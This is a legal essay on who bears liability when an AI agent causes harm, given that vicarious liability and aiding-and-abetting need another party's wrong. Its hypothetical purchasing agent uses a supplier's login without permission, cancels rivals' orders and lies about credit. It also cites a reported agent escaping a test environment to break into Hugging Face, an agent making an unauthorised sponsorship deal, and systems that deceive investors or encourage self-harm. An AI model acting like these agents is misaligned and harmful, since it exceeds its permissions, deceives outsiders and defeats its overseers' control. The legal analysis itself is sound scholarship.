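# Who Answers for an AI System's Harm When Liability Requires Another's Wrong

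## What liability for another's wrong requires, and what an AI system lacks

Tort law is the part of civil law that determines when a person who suffers harm can make someone else pay for it. Usually the wrongdoer pays, such as a careless driver or a seller who lied. But some doctrines in US and English law make one party pay for another's wrong. For example, an employer pays for a delivery driver's carelessness, and someone who knowingly helps a fraudster can have to pay for the fraud. These doctrines matter in practice because the driver and the fraudster often have no money, while the employer or the helper often does.

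AI agents fit badly into rules that make one party liable for another's wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. It can send emails, place orders and log in to websites with little human supervision, and companies now give AI agents work they used to give employees. When an employee does that work wrongfully, the employer's liability depends on the employee's wrong. An AI agent owes no legal duties, so on the usual view it commits no wrong for which the employer could be liable.

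### What a claimant has to prove

The most common tort is negligence, which is liability for carelessness. A claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. Drivers owe one to other road users, and doctors owe one to their patients. When a supply chain is long, it can be hard to tell which of the parties in it owe a duty, and to whom. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a hospital with an AI diagnostic system. The hospital very likely owes its patients a duty, but it is much less clear whether the company that trained the underlying model or the firm that prepared the data owes them one. Courts are also slower to find a duty when the claimant has lost only money and suffered no injury or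 property damage.

Breach means falling below the standard of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. A defendant who took reasonable care has not breached the duty, however bad the outcome.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the loss would not have happened but for the breach, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result. A defendant can reply that some unconnected event broke the chain between the breach and the loss. AI systems can make all of these points hard to argue, because sometimes nobody can explain why a system produced its output.

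Damage is the loss itself. A near miss gives no claim in negligence.

The Law Commission's example of a household robot shows how these elements interact. The robot injures an infant while cleaning, although its makers have tested it thoroughly and it meets every applicable standard. Nobody can find out why the injury happened. The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen it, but a machine that moves around the same rooms as a small child might foreseeably hurt the child, and the law of negligence does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. They have a better argument about breach. If they took every reasonable precaution, they may have breached no duty, and the infant would then have no claim in negligence against them.

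The tort of deceit, which US lawyers usually call fraud, requires a false statement by someone who knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and who meant the victim to rely on it. Someone who carelessly believed the statement was true has not committed deceit. The victim must also have relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

### Whose wrong, and whose fault

Primary liability is liability for one's own breach of duty. Derivative liability arises only when someone else, the primary wrongdoer, has committed a wrong. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a study of AI agents under US law, Gabison and Xian (2025) call derivative liability "secondary" and point out that an employer can face both kinds over the same event. An employer that hires a dangerous worker without checking, or fails to supervise one, is liable for its own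 carelessness. It may also be liable for what the worker did, simply because of their relationship.

A separate distinction is between fault and strict liability. Fault liability requires carelessness, or a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intent. Strict liability requires proof of harm and a specified cause, such as a defect in a product, but no fault by anyone. The two distinctions cut across each other:

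| | The payer must be at fault | The payer need not be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Primary liability** | Negligence: a company deploys a system carelessly | Product liability: a manufacturer sells a defective product that injures someone |
| **Derivative liability** | Aiding and abetting: someone knowingly gives substantial help to another's wrong | Vicarious liability: an employee commits a tort in the course of the job, and the employer pays |

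Lawyers often describe vicarious liability, known in US employment cases as respondeat superior, as strict. For the employer it is, since an employer who did nothing wrong is still liable. But the employee must have committed a tort, which normally means the employee was at fault. So a business is not vicariously liable for everything that goes wrong in its operations. If a delivery driver has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel and hits a pedestrian, the driver was not careless and committed no tort, so the employer is not vicariously liable.

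### The supplier and the purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler runs a purchasing agent on a model licensed from a developer. The agent's only instruction is to secure stock by Friday. The agent uses a supplier's login without permission, cancels rival buyers' orders, and sends the supplier a false credit statement. The supplier loses $200,000. No person ordered this conduct or knew about it.

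In AI law, the developer is the company that trained the model. The deployer is the wholesaler, which put the model to work, and the user is whoever gave the instruction.

Such conduct is plausible. According to *AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that an autonomous agent had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, without direct human instruction.

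If a human purchasing clerk had done what the agent did, knowing that the credit statement was false and meaning the supplier to rely on it, the clerk would have committed deceit. Using the login and cancelling the rivals' orders could also be wrongs. The clerk would have acted in working hours to get the employer the stock it wanted, and a court would decide the familiar question of whether this conduct fell within the scope of employment. If it did, the wholesaler would owe the supplier its loss, even though the clerk's manager knew nothing. The AI agent sent the same messages and caused the same loss, but the supplier's lawyer cannot point to a tort by the sender.

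### The argument that produces the gap

The reasoning is short enough to set out in full.

1. Derivative liability requires a wrong by someone other than the party who pays.
2. A wrong is a breach of a legal duty.
3. Only legal persons owe legal duties.
4. An AI system is not a legal person.

It follows that an AI system cannot commit the wrong on which someone else's derivative liability would depend.

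A legal person is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can owe legal duties and be sued. The least controversial step, as a statement of current law, is that AI systems are not legal persons. The Law Commission takes it as given that no one can sue or prosecute an AI system. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) defend the claim that only persons owe legal duties. They write that telling AI systems to follow the law is, for now, like telling cows or rocks to follow it. The law places duties on persons, so there is no law for any of these to follow.

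The comparison allows that cows cause harm and that someone may have to pay for it. When a cow gets through a fence and tramples a neighbour's crops, the owner may well have to pay. Any such liability comes from a rule about owners, not from proof that the cow committed trespass. The cow had no obligation to stay on its side of the fence, so its conduct is neither lawful nor unlawful, and no court asks whether it behaved reasonably or knew where the boundary was.

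The purchasing agent's conduct has the same status. The statement "the agent defrauded the supplier" is false in law, though it describes what happened well enough for most purposes, and derivative liability requires it to be true in law. O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that respondeat superior applies only where the employee has committed a tort, and that an AI agent's behaviour is truly tortious only if the agent had a legal duty to violate. English lawyers reason the same way about vicarious liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, adopted this reasoning in July 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

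Some writing on AI agents skips this step. Gabison and Xian suggest that negligence, backed by vicarious liability, may suit increasingly autonomous agents, and they assume for their analysis that the party directing an agent exercises enough control to trigger vicarious liability. Control separates an employee from an independent contractor, for whose torts the hirer is not normally liable. But control shows only that the relationship resembles employment, and vicarious liability also requires a tort by the agent.

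Under this conclusion, neither the wholesaler nor the developer is liable on the ground that the AI agent did wrong. Either may still have breached a duty of its own, and the conclusion does not protect a person who used the agent carelessly or that person's employer.

### Ways around the argument

Most of the options open to a claimant's lawyer avoid the argument without refuting it. But a claim under the employer's liability rule, or for aiding and abetting, directly raises the requirement of another's wrong. The lawyer must then either find a human whose wrong satisfies it or persuade the court that the doctrine has only ever required someone else's act, not a complete wrong.

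Several other routes avoid that requirement by making the defendant the primary wrongdoer:

- An innocent agent is someone who carries out the harmful act without the fault the law requires, like a courier who delivers a parcel without knowing that it contains a bomb. Courts treat the person who used the courier as the wrongdoer, and a claimant can try the same reasoning with software.
- Attribution of acts means counting the AI agent's message as the wholesaler's own message, and then asking whether the wholesaler broke a duty by sending it.
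- A negligence claim looks for carelessness in how the wholesaler or the developer chose, tested or supervised the system. Close to it is the non-delegable duty, a duty to see that care is taken, which its holder cannot discharge by handing the task to someone or something else.

Strict liability goes further, because the claimant need not prove that anyone was at fault. On all of these routes, the claimant can concede that an AI system owes no duties and still win.

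A legislature could go further and enact a rule of imputed fault. Courts would then judge the AI system's conduct as if a human had done it, and the developer or deployer would pay if that human would have been at fault. The first premise would require only a hypothetical wrong. Alternatively, the legislature could reject the premise that only persons owe duties. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI*, where they argue for giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights.

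The remaining option is to deny the last premise and make AI systems legal persons. Legal systems create legal personality and can grant it as they see fit. The Law Commission notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have it in some form. The Commission calls extending it to AI systems "perhaps radical", and doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant it. Personality would give claimants someone to sue, but developers could use their systems as liability shields, and arranging for an AI system to hold the funds it needs to pay a judgment would be complicated.

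This last difficulty seems decisive for the supplier, at least if it can sue only the new person, because a $200,000 judgment against a purchasing agent with no assets is worth nothing. Legal personality would help if it made the wholesaler vicariously liable for the agent's tort, as it would be for the clerk's. But then the useful part of the reform is the duty, which a legislature can create without the rest of the reform.

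### No duty, and perhaps no state of mind

An AI system has no legal duties, so it cannot breach one. It may also lack the state of mind that some wrongs require. Either gap can exist without the other, though discussions of AI liability often treat them as one.

Suppose the purchasing agent had cancelled the rivals' orders by mistake. Negligence requires no intention to harm, so a court would not need to ask what the agent wanted. The supplier still could not say that the agent was negligent, but only because the agent owed it no duty of care.

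The Law Commission describes the opposite case, in which the duty exists but the guilty mind is missing. A company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more of them to sign, and it sends such statements without any employee reading them. In the UK it is a crime to make a false statement to induce someone to enter certain investment agreements, if the maker knows that the statement is false or is reckless about it. The company is a legal person, so the prohibition plainly applies to it. Even if the statements count as the company's own, a prosecutor still has to prove that the company knew a statement was false, or was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, and perhaps nobody there knew or suspected anything. What the AI system "knew" does not count, because the offence depends on the accused's state of mind.

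Whether an AI system can have a state of mind is disputed. O'Keefe et al. argue that many of the mental states that matter in law are functional. On their view, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end, which a system can have without any inner experience. Older legal language supports the opposing view. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US tort law, defines an "act" as an outward manifestation of the actor's will, which on a strict reading would mean that an AI system does not even act.

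The supplier's case shows why it pays to keep the two gaps apart. Imagine that the agent's logs contain a line noting that the wholesaler's credit is worse than the statement it is about to send. Many people would say that the agent knew the statement was false, and O'Keefe et al. would count the line as good evidence of knowledge. The supplier's lawyer could win that whole debate and still have no tort by the agent, because an agent with no duty to be honest breaks none by lying. Now imagine instead that a legislature had placed a duty of honesty on AI agents. The lawyer would have a duty to plead, and would still have to prove what the agent knew. Deceit requires both. So a lawyer who pleads deceit on the strength of the agent's own conduct takes on two problems, and a lawyer who can frame the claim as negligence mostly takes on one. (Only mostly, since the standard of reasonable care often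 depends on what a person knew at the time.)

### When a gap is a problem

The Law Commission uses the term "liability gaps" for situations where no natural or legal person is liable for the harm an AI system causes, or for its other conduct. Such a gap exists only when derivative liability fails because there is no wrong by another to rely on, and no one in the supply chain has breached a duty or is strictly liable. Even where someone is liable in principle, a claimant can lose for practical reasons. Explaining why a system behaved as it did may require expensive experts, and the data they need may be a trade secret.

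The Commission says the autonomy of AI systems makes such gaps possible but not certain, and that they are more likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems than with predictable ones. It also does not treat every gap as a defect in the law. People already suffer plenty of harm for which nobody has to pay, so the Commission considers whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

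That test is sensible, and it gives different results for the household robot and the purchasing agent. If the robot's makers took all reasonable care, the infant may be no worse off in negligence than a child hurt by a careful human cleaner in a freak accident. The law has long tolerated that result, whether or not it should. The supplier has a stronger complaint, because if a clerk with the same instruction had knowingly sent the same false statement, the wholesaler would probably have had to pay. Unless one of the other routes to liability works, the wholesaler avoids paying because it replaced the clerk with software.

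## Testing a claim under the employer's liability rule

The supplier's lawyer will probably start by claiming that the wholesaler is liable as an employer, because that claim would have worked if a clerk had sent the false credit statement. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces the US rule that an employer is liable for torts that employees commit while acting within the scope of their employment. The Restatement is a summary of US agency law that courts often follow but do not have to. English law has much the same rule.

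A claimant must prove three things: that the person who did the harm was the defendant's employee or in a similar position, that this person committed a tort, and that the tort was sufficiently linked to the job. A claim based on the purchasing agent's conduct faces some difficulty on each point, but the missing tort is by far the most serious.

### Whether software can be an employee

In US law an employee is a kind of agent, so the lawyer has to begin with the definition of an agent. In the Restatement's description, quoted by Desai (2026), one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's right of control, with power to affect the principal's legal relations.

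Much of this fits the purchasing agent. It buys stock for the wholesaler, its orders can leave the wholesaler owing money, and the wholesaler can change its instructions or switch it off. The obstacle is the word "person", because under the Restatement's official comment to section 1.04, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same legal position as someone whose other equipment malfunctions. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, also excludes machines and programs, even when they serve as intermediaries.

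Under this view, the instrument theory, users are still liable for their own carelessness, just as a builder is liable for carelessly dropping a hammer off a roof. That liability doesn't depend on treating the tool as an employee. The theory may not last. The comment covers programs as they stood when the Restatement appeared in 2006, and Powell expects truly autonomous systems to test who or what can count as a person in agency law.

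If a court did look past the word "person", it would still have to decide whether the purchasing agent resembles an employee or an independent contractor. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, says courts consider how much control the hirer has, who provides the equipment, whether the worker hires helpers, and who bears the financial risk and stands to profit. These factors help show whether the worker is in business on their own account, which software never is. The purchasing agent owns nothing, risks nothing and keeps no profit, so it looks like an employee on most of the factors.

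By contrast, Yao (2026) argues that someone who tells an AI agent what to achieve and lets it decide how is more like a client hiring a contractor than an employer directing staff. Yao makes this argument in *Acting with AI*, a framework for dividing liability between the users and developers of AI agents. The wholesaler told the agent only to secure stock by Friday, so on this view the wholesaler would not automatically be liable for the agent's methods.

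That seems too generous to the wholesaler. The Restatement's description depends on the *right* of control, and the wholesaler could have insisted on approving every message, though it chose not to. The contractor rule is also easier to accept because the victim can sue the contractor, which a supplier who loses money to a software "contractor" cannot do. Yao would place the loss on whichever developer or deployer gave the agent such wide powers. Here the wholesaler deployed the agent, so it could still have to pay, though not under the employer's rule.

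### An employee who did nothing wrong

An employment relationship alone does not make the employer liable, as a shooting on a Mississippi train shows. In 1886 a conductor named Carlin shot and seriously injured a passenger named Jopes. There was some evidence that Jopes had approached him with an open knife. The trial judge told the jury that the railroad had to pay compensation even if Carlin had honestly but mistakenly believed he was in danger, and the jury awarded $9,500.

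In *New Orleans and Northeastern Railroad Company v. Jopes* (1891), Justice Brewer, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reversed the judgment against the railroad. A person who reasonably believes that an attack is coming may lawfully use force, even if mistaken. If an employee's act is lawful and justified, and the employee is not personally responsible for it, the employer is not responsible either. This applied even to a railroad, which owed its passengers a stricter duty than ordinary employers owed the public, because the railroad had in effect promised only that its staff would not wrong passengers, and a conductor does not wrong a passenger by acting in self-defence.

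Brewer also put the point more broadly, writing that on general principles the employer should be free from liability if the person who caused the injury is free from all civil and criminal liability. This broad version would defeat the supplier's claim, because software has no liability of any kind. The narrower version fits the purchasing agent less well, because the agent's false statement was not lawful in the way that self-defence is. No law permitted the agent to make the statement or prohibited it from doing so.

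The rest of Brewer's reasoning helps the supplier more than the result does. To test the railroad's liability, Brewer imagined a carrier with no staff who shot the passenger himself in the same circumstances. That carrier would have acted lawfully, and Brewer saw no reason to treat him worse for having a conductor. If the wholesaler's owner, instead of the purchasing agent, had used the supplier's login, cancelled the rivals' orders and sent the credit statement knowing it was false, the owner would have committed deceit. The comparison therefore doesn't clear the wholesaler as it did the railroad. But it doesn't prove the supplier's claim, because the employer's rule still requires a tort by the employee, and the comparison assumes that the owner knew what the agent's logs contained.

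### The Taskforce's answer for English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which gives English lawyers an answer specific to AI systems and covers harm that nobody intended.

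The Taskforce concluded that no one can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce reasoned that a party can be vicariously liable only for the actions of another legal person who is itself liable, which rules out an AI system.

An employer is still liable for a human employee who misuses an AI system. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, writes that this is no different from any other case in which an employer is liable for its staff. A hospital or other body with a non-delegable duty is also in a different position, because its liability is based on its own duty.

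The Legal Statement does not bind any court, but it will probably carry weight. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chaired the Taskforce, and Whittaker, who was in the expert group that supported the drafters, points out that courts have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The Taskforce was less certain about the future than about current law. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce acknowledged courts may struggle to impose liability on AI providers at higher levels of autonomy without developing tort law.

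The summaries define vicarious liability slightly differently. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes it as liability for another person's *torts*, while Mishcon de Reya's summary requires the other person to be *liable*. The difference usually doesn't matter, because someone who commits a tort is usually liable for it, but claimants have sometimes made an employer pay when they could not sue the employee at all.

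### Employees whom the victim could not sue

Mr and Mrs Broom ran a public house for their employer. While carrying beer up from the cellar, Mr Broom left a trapdoor open behind the bar, and Mrs Broom fell through it. At the time, a wife could not sue her husband for personal injury. The employer argued that it did not have to pay because Mr Broom did not have to.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Broom v Morgan* (1953), and the employer had to pay. *The Vicarious Liability of a Master for the Torts of His Servant*, a note in the University of New Brunswick's law journal, quotes Lord Justice Denning's explanation that Mr Broom had "an immunity from suit and not an immunity from duty or liability". He had wronged his wife and was liable to her. No court would enforce that liability against him, but the court would enforce the employer's.

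US law had reached the same position earlier. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), Judge Cardozo of New York's highest court reasoned that a husband's negligence towards his wife is unlawful even though the law spares him from paying for it. Section 217 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) generalises the point by separating privileges from immunities. A privilege, such as self-defence, makes the act lawful, so an employer can rely on one that the employee properly exercised on its behalf. Jopes lost because the conductor had such a privilege. An employer cannot rely on an employee's personal immunity, because an immunity removes only the remedy and leaves the act unlawful. Mrs Broom therefore won even though her husband was immune.

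The supplier's lawyer would argue that the purchasing agent is in Mr Broom's position, and the argument has some force. The agent did what would be wrong if a human did it, and the supplier cannot sue the agent because of what it is, regardless of how it acted. The wholesaler would be avoiding liability because of a feature of its worker that has nothing to do with whether the supplier deserves to be paid, which the court did not let Mrs Broom's employer do.

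But the comparison fails because an AI system would not be liable even if the bar on suing it were removed. In 1962 Parliament gave spouses the right to sue each other in tort. A wife in Mrs Broom's position could then sue her husband over the trapdoor without Parliament creating a new duty, because he had always owed her one. If Parliament now allowed people to sue software and changed nothing else, the supplier could sue the purchasing agent but would lose, because the agent would have broken no duty. An AI system is therefore closer to an actor that did no wrong than to a wrongdoer with an immunity. It still differs from Jopes's conductor, because the law judged his conduct and approved of it but does not judge the agent's conduct at all.

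*Broom* still helps the supplier in one way, because Denning's account depends on treating the bar between spouses as procedural, and this was open to argument. The High Court of Australia considered *Broom* in a workers' compensation case in which an employer had compensated an injured wife and sought reimbursement from her negligent husband. The court held that the husband did not have to reimburse the employer, and it discussed whether the bar was procedural or substantive. If the bar was substantive, Mr Broom had committed no tort against his wife, and his employer would have paid for something that was never a tort, which is what the supplier is asking the wholesaler to do.

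### Transferring liability or attributing acts

Whether that reading of *Broom* can be right depends on what the employer's rule does. Under the "servant's tort" theory, it transfers liability, so the employer as well as the employee must answer for the employee's tort. Under the "master's tort" theory, it attributes acts, so what the employee did counts as something the employer did, and the employer is liable only if it thereby broke a duty of its own. *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability* (2019) traces the long argument between the two theories and finds that this history partly explains why the modern law is incoherent.

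In most cases the choice makes no difference, because employer and employee owe the victim the same duty of care. It mattered in the High Court of Australia's *Darling Island Stevedoring and Lighterage Company Limited v Long* (1957). A dock worker said he had fallen into a ship's hold because a hatch beam was not fastened. Safety regulations placed the duty to fasten it on the person in charge on the spot, here the foreman, and not on the company employing him. All five judges held that the company was not liable for the foreman's breach, but they disagreed about why.

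Justices Kitto and Taylor followed the attribution theory. They treated the foreman's conduct as the company's "with all its objective qualities", but without the wrongfulness it had because of the foreman's personal duty. The company had no duty to fasten the beam, so the conduct attributed to it was not a breach. Justice Fullagar held that an employer is liable for another person's breach of that person's own duty, which is the transfer theory, but he did not extend this to a duty that the regulations placed on the foreman alone.

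The purchasing agent case reverses the Australian dock case, where the worker had a duty and the company had none. Here the wholesaler has a duty not to deceive its suppliers, but the agent has no duty. The supplier loses under the transfer theory because the agent has no liability to transfer. The supplier could win under the attribution theory if a court treated the false statement as the wholesaler's and found that the wholesaler broke its own duty by making it. The supplier would still need to prove that the wholesaler knew the statement was false, and it is doubtful that knowledge in the agent's logs is one of the "objective qualities" that Kitto and Taylor had in mind.

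Denning preferred a version of the attribution theory. In *Broom* he suggested that an employer who sends out a lorry has a duty to see that the driver takes care, so careless driving is a breach by both. He repeated the idea in *Jones v Staveley Iron and Chemical*, a case about an injury caused by a crane driver. There he described the employer as liable for its own fault, committed through the employee.

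When that case reached the House of Lords in 1956, the judges rejected Denning's theory. They still held the employer liable, but on the ground that the crane driver had been negligent. Lord Reid said that the rule makes an employer who is not at fault liable for an employee's fault. He thought the old Latin maxims added nothing to it, and that *respondeat superior* "merely states the rule badly in two words".

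*ICI v Shatwell* (1965) made the supplier's position worse. Two brothers, both trained in handling explosives, tested detonators without taking shelter, which the safety regulations forbade. The explosion injured them both, and one sued ICI, their employer, for the other's part in it. The House of Lords held that he had freely accepted the risk, so he had no claim against his brother and therefore none against ICI. Under Lord Pearce's statement of the rule, which also accounts for *Broom*, an employer is not liable unless the employee is, but cannot take advantage of an employee's immunity from suit.

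After *Shatwell*, an English trial judge has little room to use the attribution theory. The judge would have to distinguish a rule that the House of Lords stated generally, in favour of a theory the House had rejected nine years before *Shatwell*. The theory would have a better chance on appeal to the Supreme Court, and perhaps in the courts of another common law country. *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability* cites a 2018 Australian judgment that endorsed the master's tort theory in passing. But the Taskforce's conclusion seems right as a statement of current English law.

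### Proposals to extend the rule

Several scholars would change that law, or argue that courts can. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior compares the analogies lawyers have used for AI systems, including products, animals and slaves, and concludes that the best analogy is an agent. The person or company behind the system would then be strictly liable under respondeat superior. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes that a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The corporation would then have to answer for the algorithm's harms as if a human employee had caused them.

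The wholesaler would probably meet that test, since it chose the agent's task and permissions and wanted the stock. The developer might meet it too, since it trained the model and earns licence fees from it. But both proposals would have to do more than show that software resembles an employee, because the supplier also needs something to stand in for the employee's tort. Diamantis's "as if" provides this only by replacing the missing tort with a hypothetical one.

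Huberman addresses this problem most directly. He agrees that AI systems owe no duties and that, under traditional tort law, the harm they cause may resemble harm from a natural event, for which no one pays. But people deploy AI systems to get work done, which they don't do with natural events. Someone who hurts another person by doing a task carelessly may be liable, but may not be if they reasonably deploy a machine that does the task the same way and causes the same harm. Huberman would close this gap by having courts judge the machine's outward behaviour against the standard of a reasonable person. A machine that fell short would have committed a tort for the purposes of the employer's rule, and its deployer would pay.

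Huberman calls such machines "pure legal agents". They could create legal consequences for their deployers but would have no rights or liabilities of their own. An ordinary agent has to agree to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty, and a machine does neither. He argues that the law needs those requirements because human agents have interests of their own, which might conflict with the principal's. A machine that exists only to serve its deployer has no such interests, so the requirements would be unnecessary.

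Defenders of the instrument theory can reasonably reply that the law already has rules for people who cause harm with tools, and does not need to pretend that the tool is an employee. Ordinary vicarious liability adds a second defendant to a first. The employee remains liable and may even have to reimburse the employer. In *Lister v Romford Ice*, a 1957 House of Lords decision, a lorry driver had carelessly injured his father, who was working as his helper. The employer's insurers paid the father's damages and then recovered about £1,600 from the driver. With software, there is no first defendant and no one to reimburse the employer. The result is a new rule, though possibly a good one, that makes deployers pay whenever a machine does worse than a reasonable person would have done.

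Huberman more or less accepts this. He describes his approach as controversial and as a rethinking of existing categories, and he hopes it will also give policymakers options. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on private law, is among the works that would leave the job to legislation. Huberman's theory would also have to be extended somewhat to help the supplier. He writes about physical machines, such as self-driving cars, that injure people or damage property by accident. The purchasing agent has no body, and it caused a purely financial loss by making a false statement. Judging whether a car drove carefully also does not require deciding what the car knew.

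The instrument theory describes current law better, but it does not explain why the wholesaler should be better off for having replaced the clerk with an AI system. Unlike a hammer, an AI system can decide to obtain stock by lying about someone's credit. Huberman's strongest point is that deployers want these systems for their ability to choose their own methods, and it is hard to see why the choice of method should then release the deployer from liability.

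### Unforeseen acts and the "frolic"

If a court accepted one of these proposals, or a legislature enacted one, the wholesaler's next defence would be that nobody told the agent to break into an account or lie. An employer is not liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes, but remains liable for a minor detour.

Two old cases count against the wholesaler. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival company's bus against his employer's instructions. Mr Justice Willes held that the instructions made no difference, because otherwise employers could escape liability by secretly telling their staff to behave. By the same reasoning, an instruction in the purchasing agent's prompt to obey the law should not protect the wholesaler. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a law firm was liable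 for its managing clerk, who had tricked a client into signing over her property, even though he kept the proceeds. The case against the wholesaler is stronger than the one against the firm, because its purchasing agent lied to get stock for the business.

The employer does not have to foresee the particular act either. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk member of the US Coast Guard turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, causing his ship to fall against the dock and damage it. A federal appeals court held the government liable. As Huberman explains, the court thought that an enterprise should pay for accidents characteristic of its activities, and seamen regularly crossed that dock drunk. It would have decided differently if the man had damaged something in the street on his way back to the ship, because that would have been part of his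 private life.

Yao thinks the deployer of a purchasing agent can use the frolic defence, though the defence is odd for an agent with no private life. In his framework, an AI agent is on a "computational frolic" when it replaces the user's objective with another without checking with the user. The user's responsibility then ends, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. One of his examples is a companion chatbot that drifts, over many conversations, into encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm.

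To tell a frolic from an unauthorised shortcut, Yao would have courts examine the agent's logs for answers to four questions:

- Did a human set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Did it take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

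A missing chain, or a new final aim that no human approved, points to a frolic. If the chain is there but the means were unauthorised, Yao applies the comparison with a contractor instead. His example is an incident the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao does not treat this as a frolic because the sponsorship, though unauthorised, was a way of getting the man to Davos.

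The purchasing agent's conduct is similar. The login, the cancelled orders and the credit statement were ways of securing stock by Friday. The agent had no permission to use the supplier's login and never asked for confirmation before affecting outsiders. Under Yao's own test, this is an unauthorised means to an authorised end, so the wholesaler cannot call it a frolic.

Even where an agent's objective has drifted, the comparison with a frolic seems weak. A delivery driver who takes the van to visit a friend is pursuing the driver's own interests, and it would be harsh to make the employer pay for any resulting harm. An AI agent that drifts is failing in a way that such systems are known to fail. Under Huberman's version of the rule, the deployer is liable when the harm is connected to the characteristic risks of deployment, and drift is surely one of these. A better candidate for a frolic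 would be an agent that an outsider had hijacked with hidden instructions, since it would then be acting for someone else. But a court might find that vulnerability to hijacking is itself a characteristic risk.

David Vladeck makes a more basic objection in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He argues that the law has always been able to treat machines as instruments of a person or company because a human decided what they would do. A fully autonomous machine may act on decisions that no one can trace to human instructions. It would then be doubtful that the machine was anyone's agent, and the law would need a basis other than agency for making people pay. Vladeck favours strict liability in such cases.

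Vladeck's argument would defeat the supplier's claim at every step, because a machine without a principal has no employer whose business it could be doing. But unpredictability alone cannot leave a machine without a principal. The Coast Guard did not predict that its seaman would turn the wheels, and he was still its employee. The employer's liability rule depends on a right to control the worker, and the wholesaler had that right because it set the agent's goal and could stop the agent at any time. Vladeck's argument would be stronger for a machine that chose its own goals, or one that nobody could switch off.

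California has partly addressed this problem. As Yao describes it, AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. A wholesaler there would have trouble arguing that its agent had simply acted on its own. But the supplier still has to prove every element of its claim before any defence matters, and AB 316 does not make an AI agent's conduct a tort.

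### What the supplier's lawyer can plead

The claim against the wholesaler is therefore strong on the link to the job, and arguable on the relationship if a court will look past the word "person", but it fails because there is no tort. In England the lawyer would have to ask the Supreme Court to depart from *Shatwell*. In the United States each state's highest court can develop that state's common law, but the rule as stated in the Restatement covers torts by employees, so the lawyer would be asking the court to change it.

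The supplier would do better to look for a human employee who did something wrong, as the Taskforce's reasoning allows. None of the wholesaler's staff knew about the false statement, so none committed deceit. But somebody configured the agent, gave it access to outside accounts and let it send statements about the wholesaler's credit without review. If that person was careless and owed the supplier a duty of care, the wholesaler would be vicariously liable in the ordinary way. The duty would be the hardest element to prove, because the supplier lost only money.

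## Testing a claim for aiding and abetting, or for acting through an innocent agent

If a claim under the employer's rule fails, the supplier's lawyer could allege that the wholesaler or the developer aided and abetted the purchasing agent by knowingly giving it substantial help to deceive the supplier. Anyone can be liable as a helper, so the lawyer would no longer have to show that software resembles an employee. But the lawyer would have to prove what the helper knew, which does not matter in a claim against an employer.

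### What a helper must know and do

In the leading US case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held Linda Hamilton liable for a killing her partner, Bernard Welch, committed during a burglary. Welch stole antiques and jewelry, and Hamilton kept track of the stock in their basement, did secretarial work and accepted buyers' cheques in her own name. By 1978 the couple made over $1 million a year, according to Whittemore's summary of the case, *Halberstam v. Welch*. In 1980 Welch killed Michael Halberstam while burgling his house. Hamilton was not there, and nobody alleged that she knew of the killing, as Tomaszewski notes in an account for the Charity & Security Network.

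In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) the court required three things:

- The person whom the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury.
- When giving the help, the defendant must be generally aware of playing a part in illegal or tortious activity.
- The defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the main violation.

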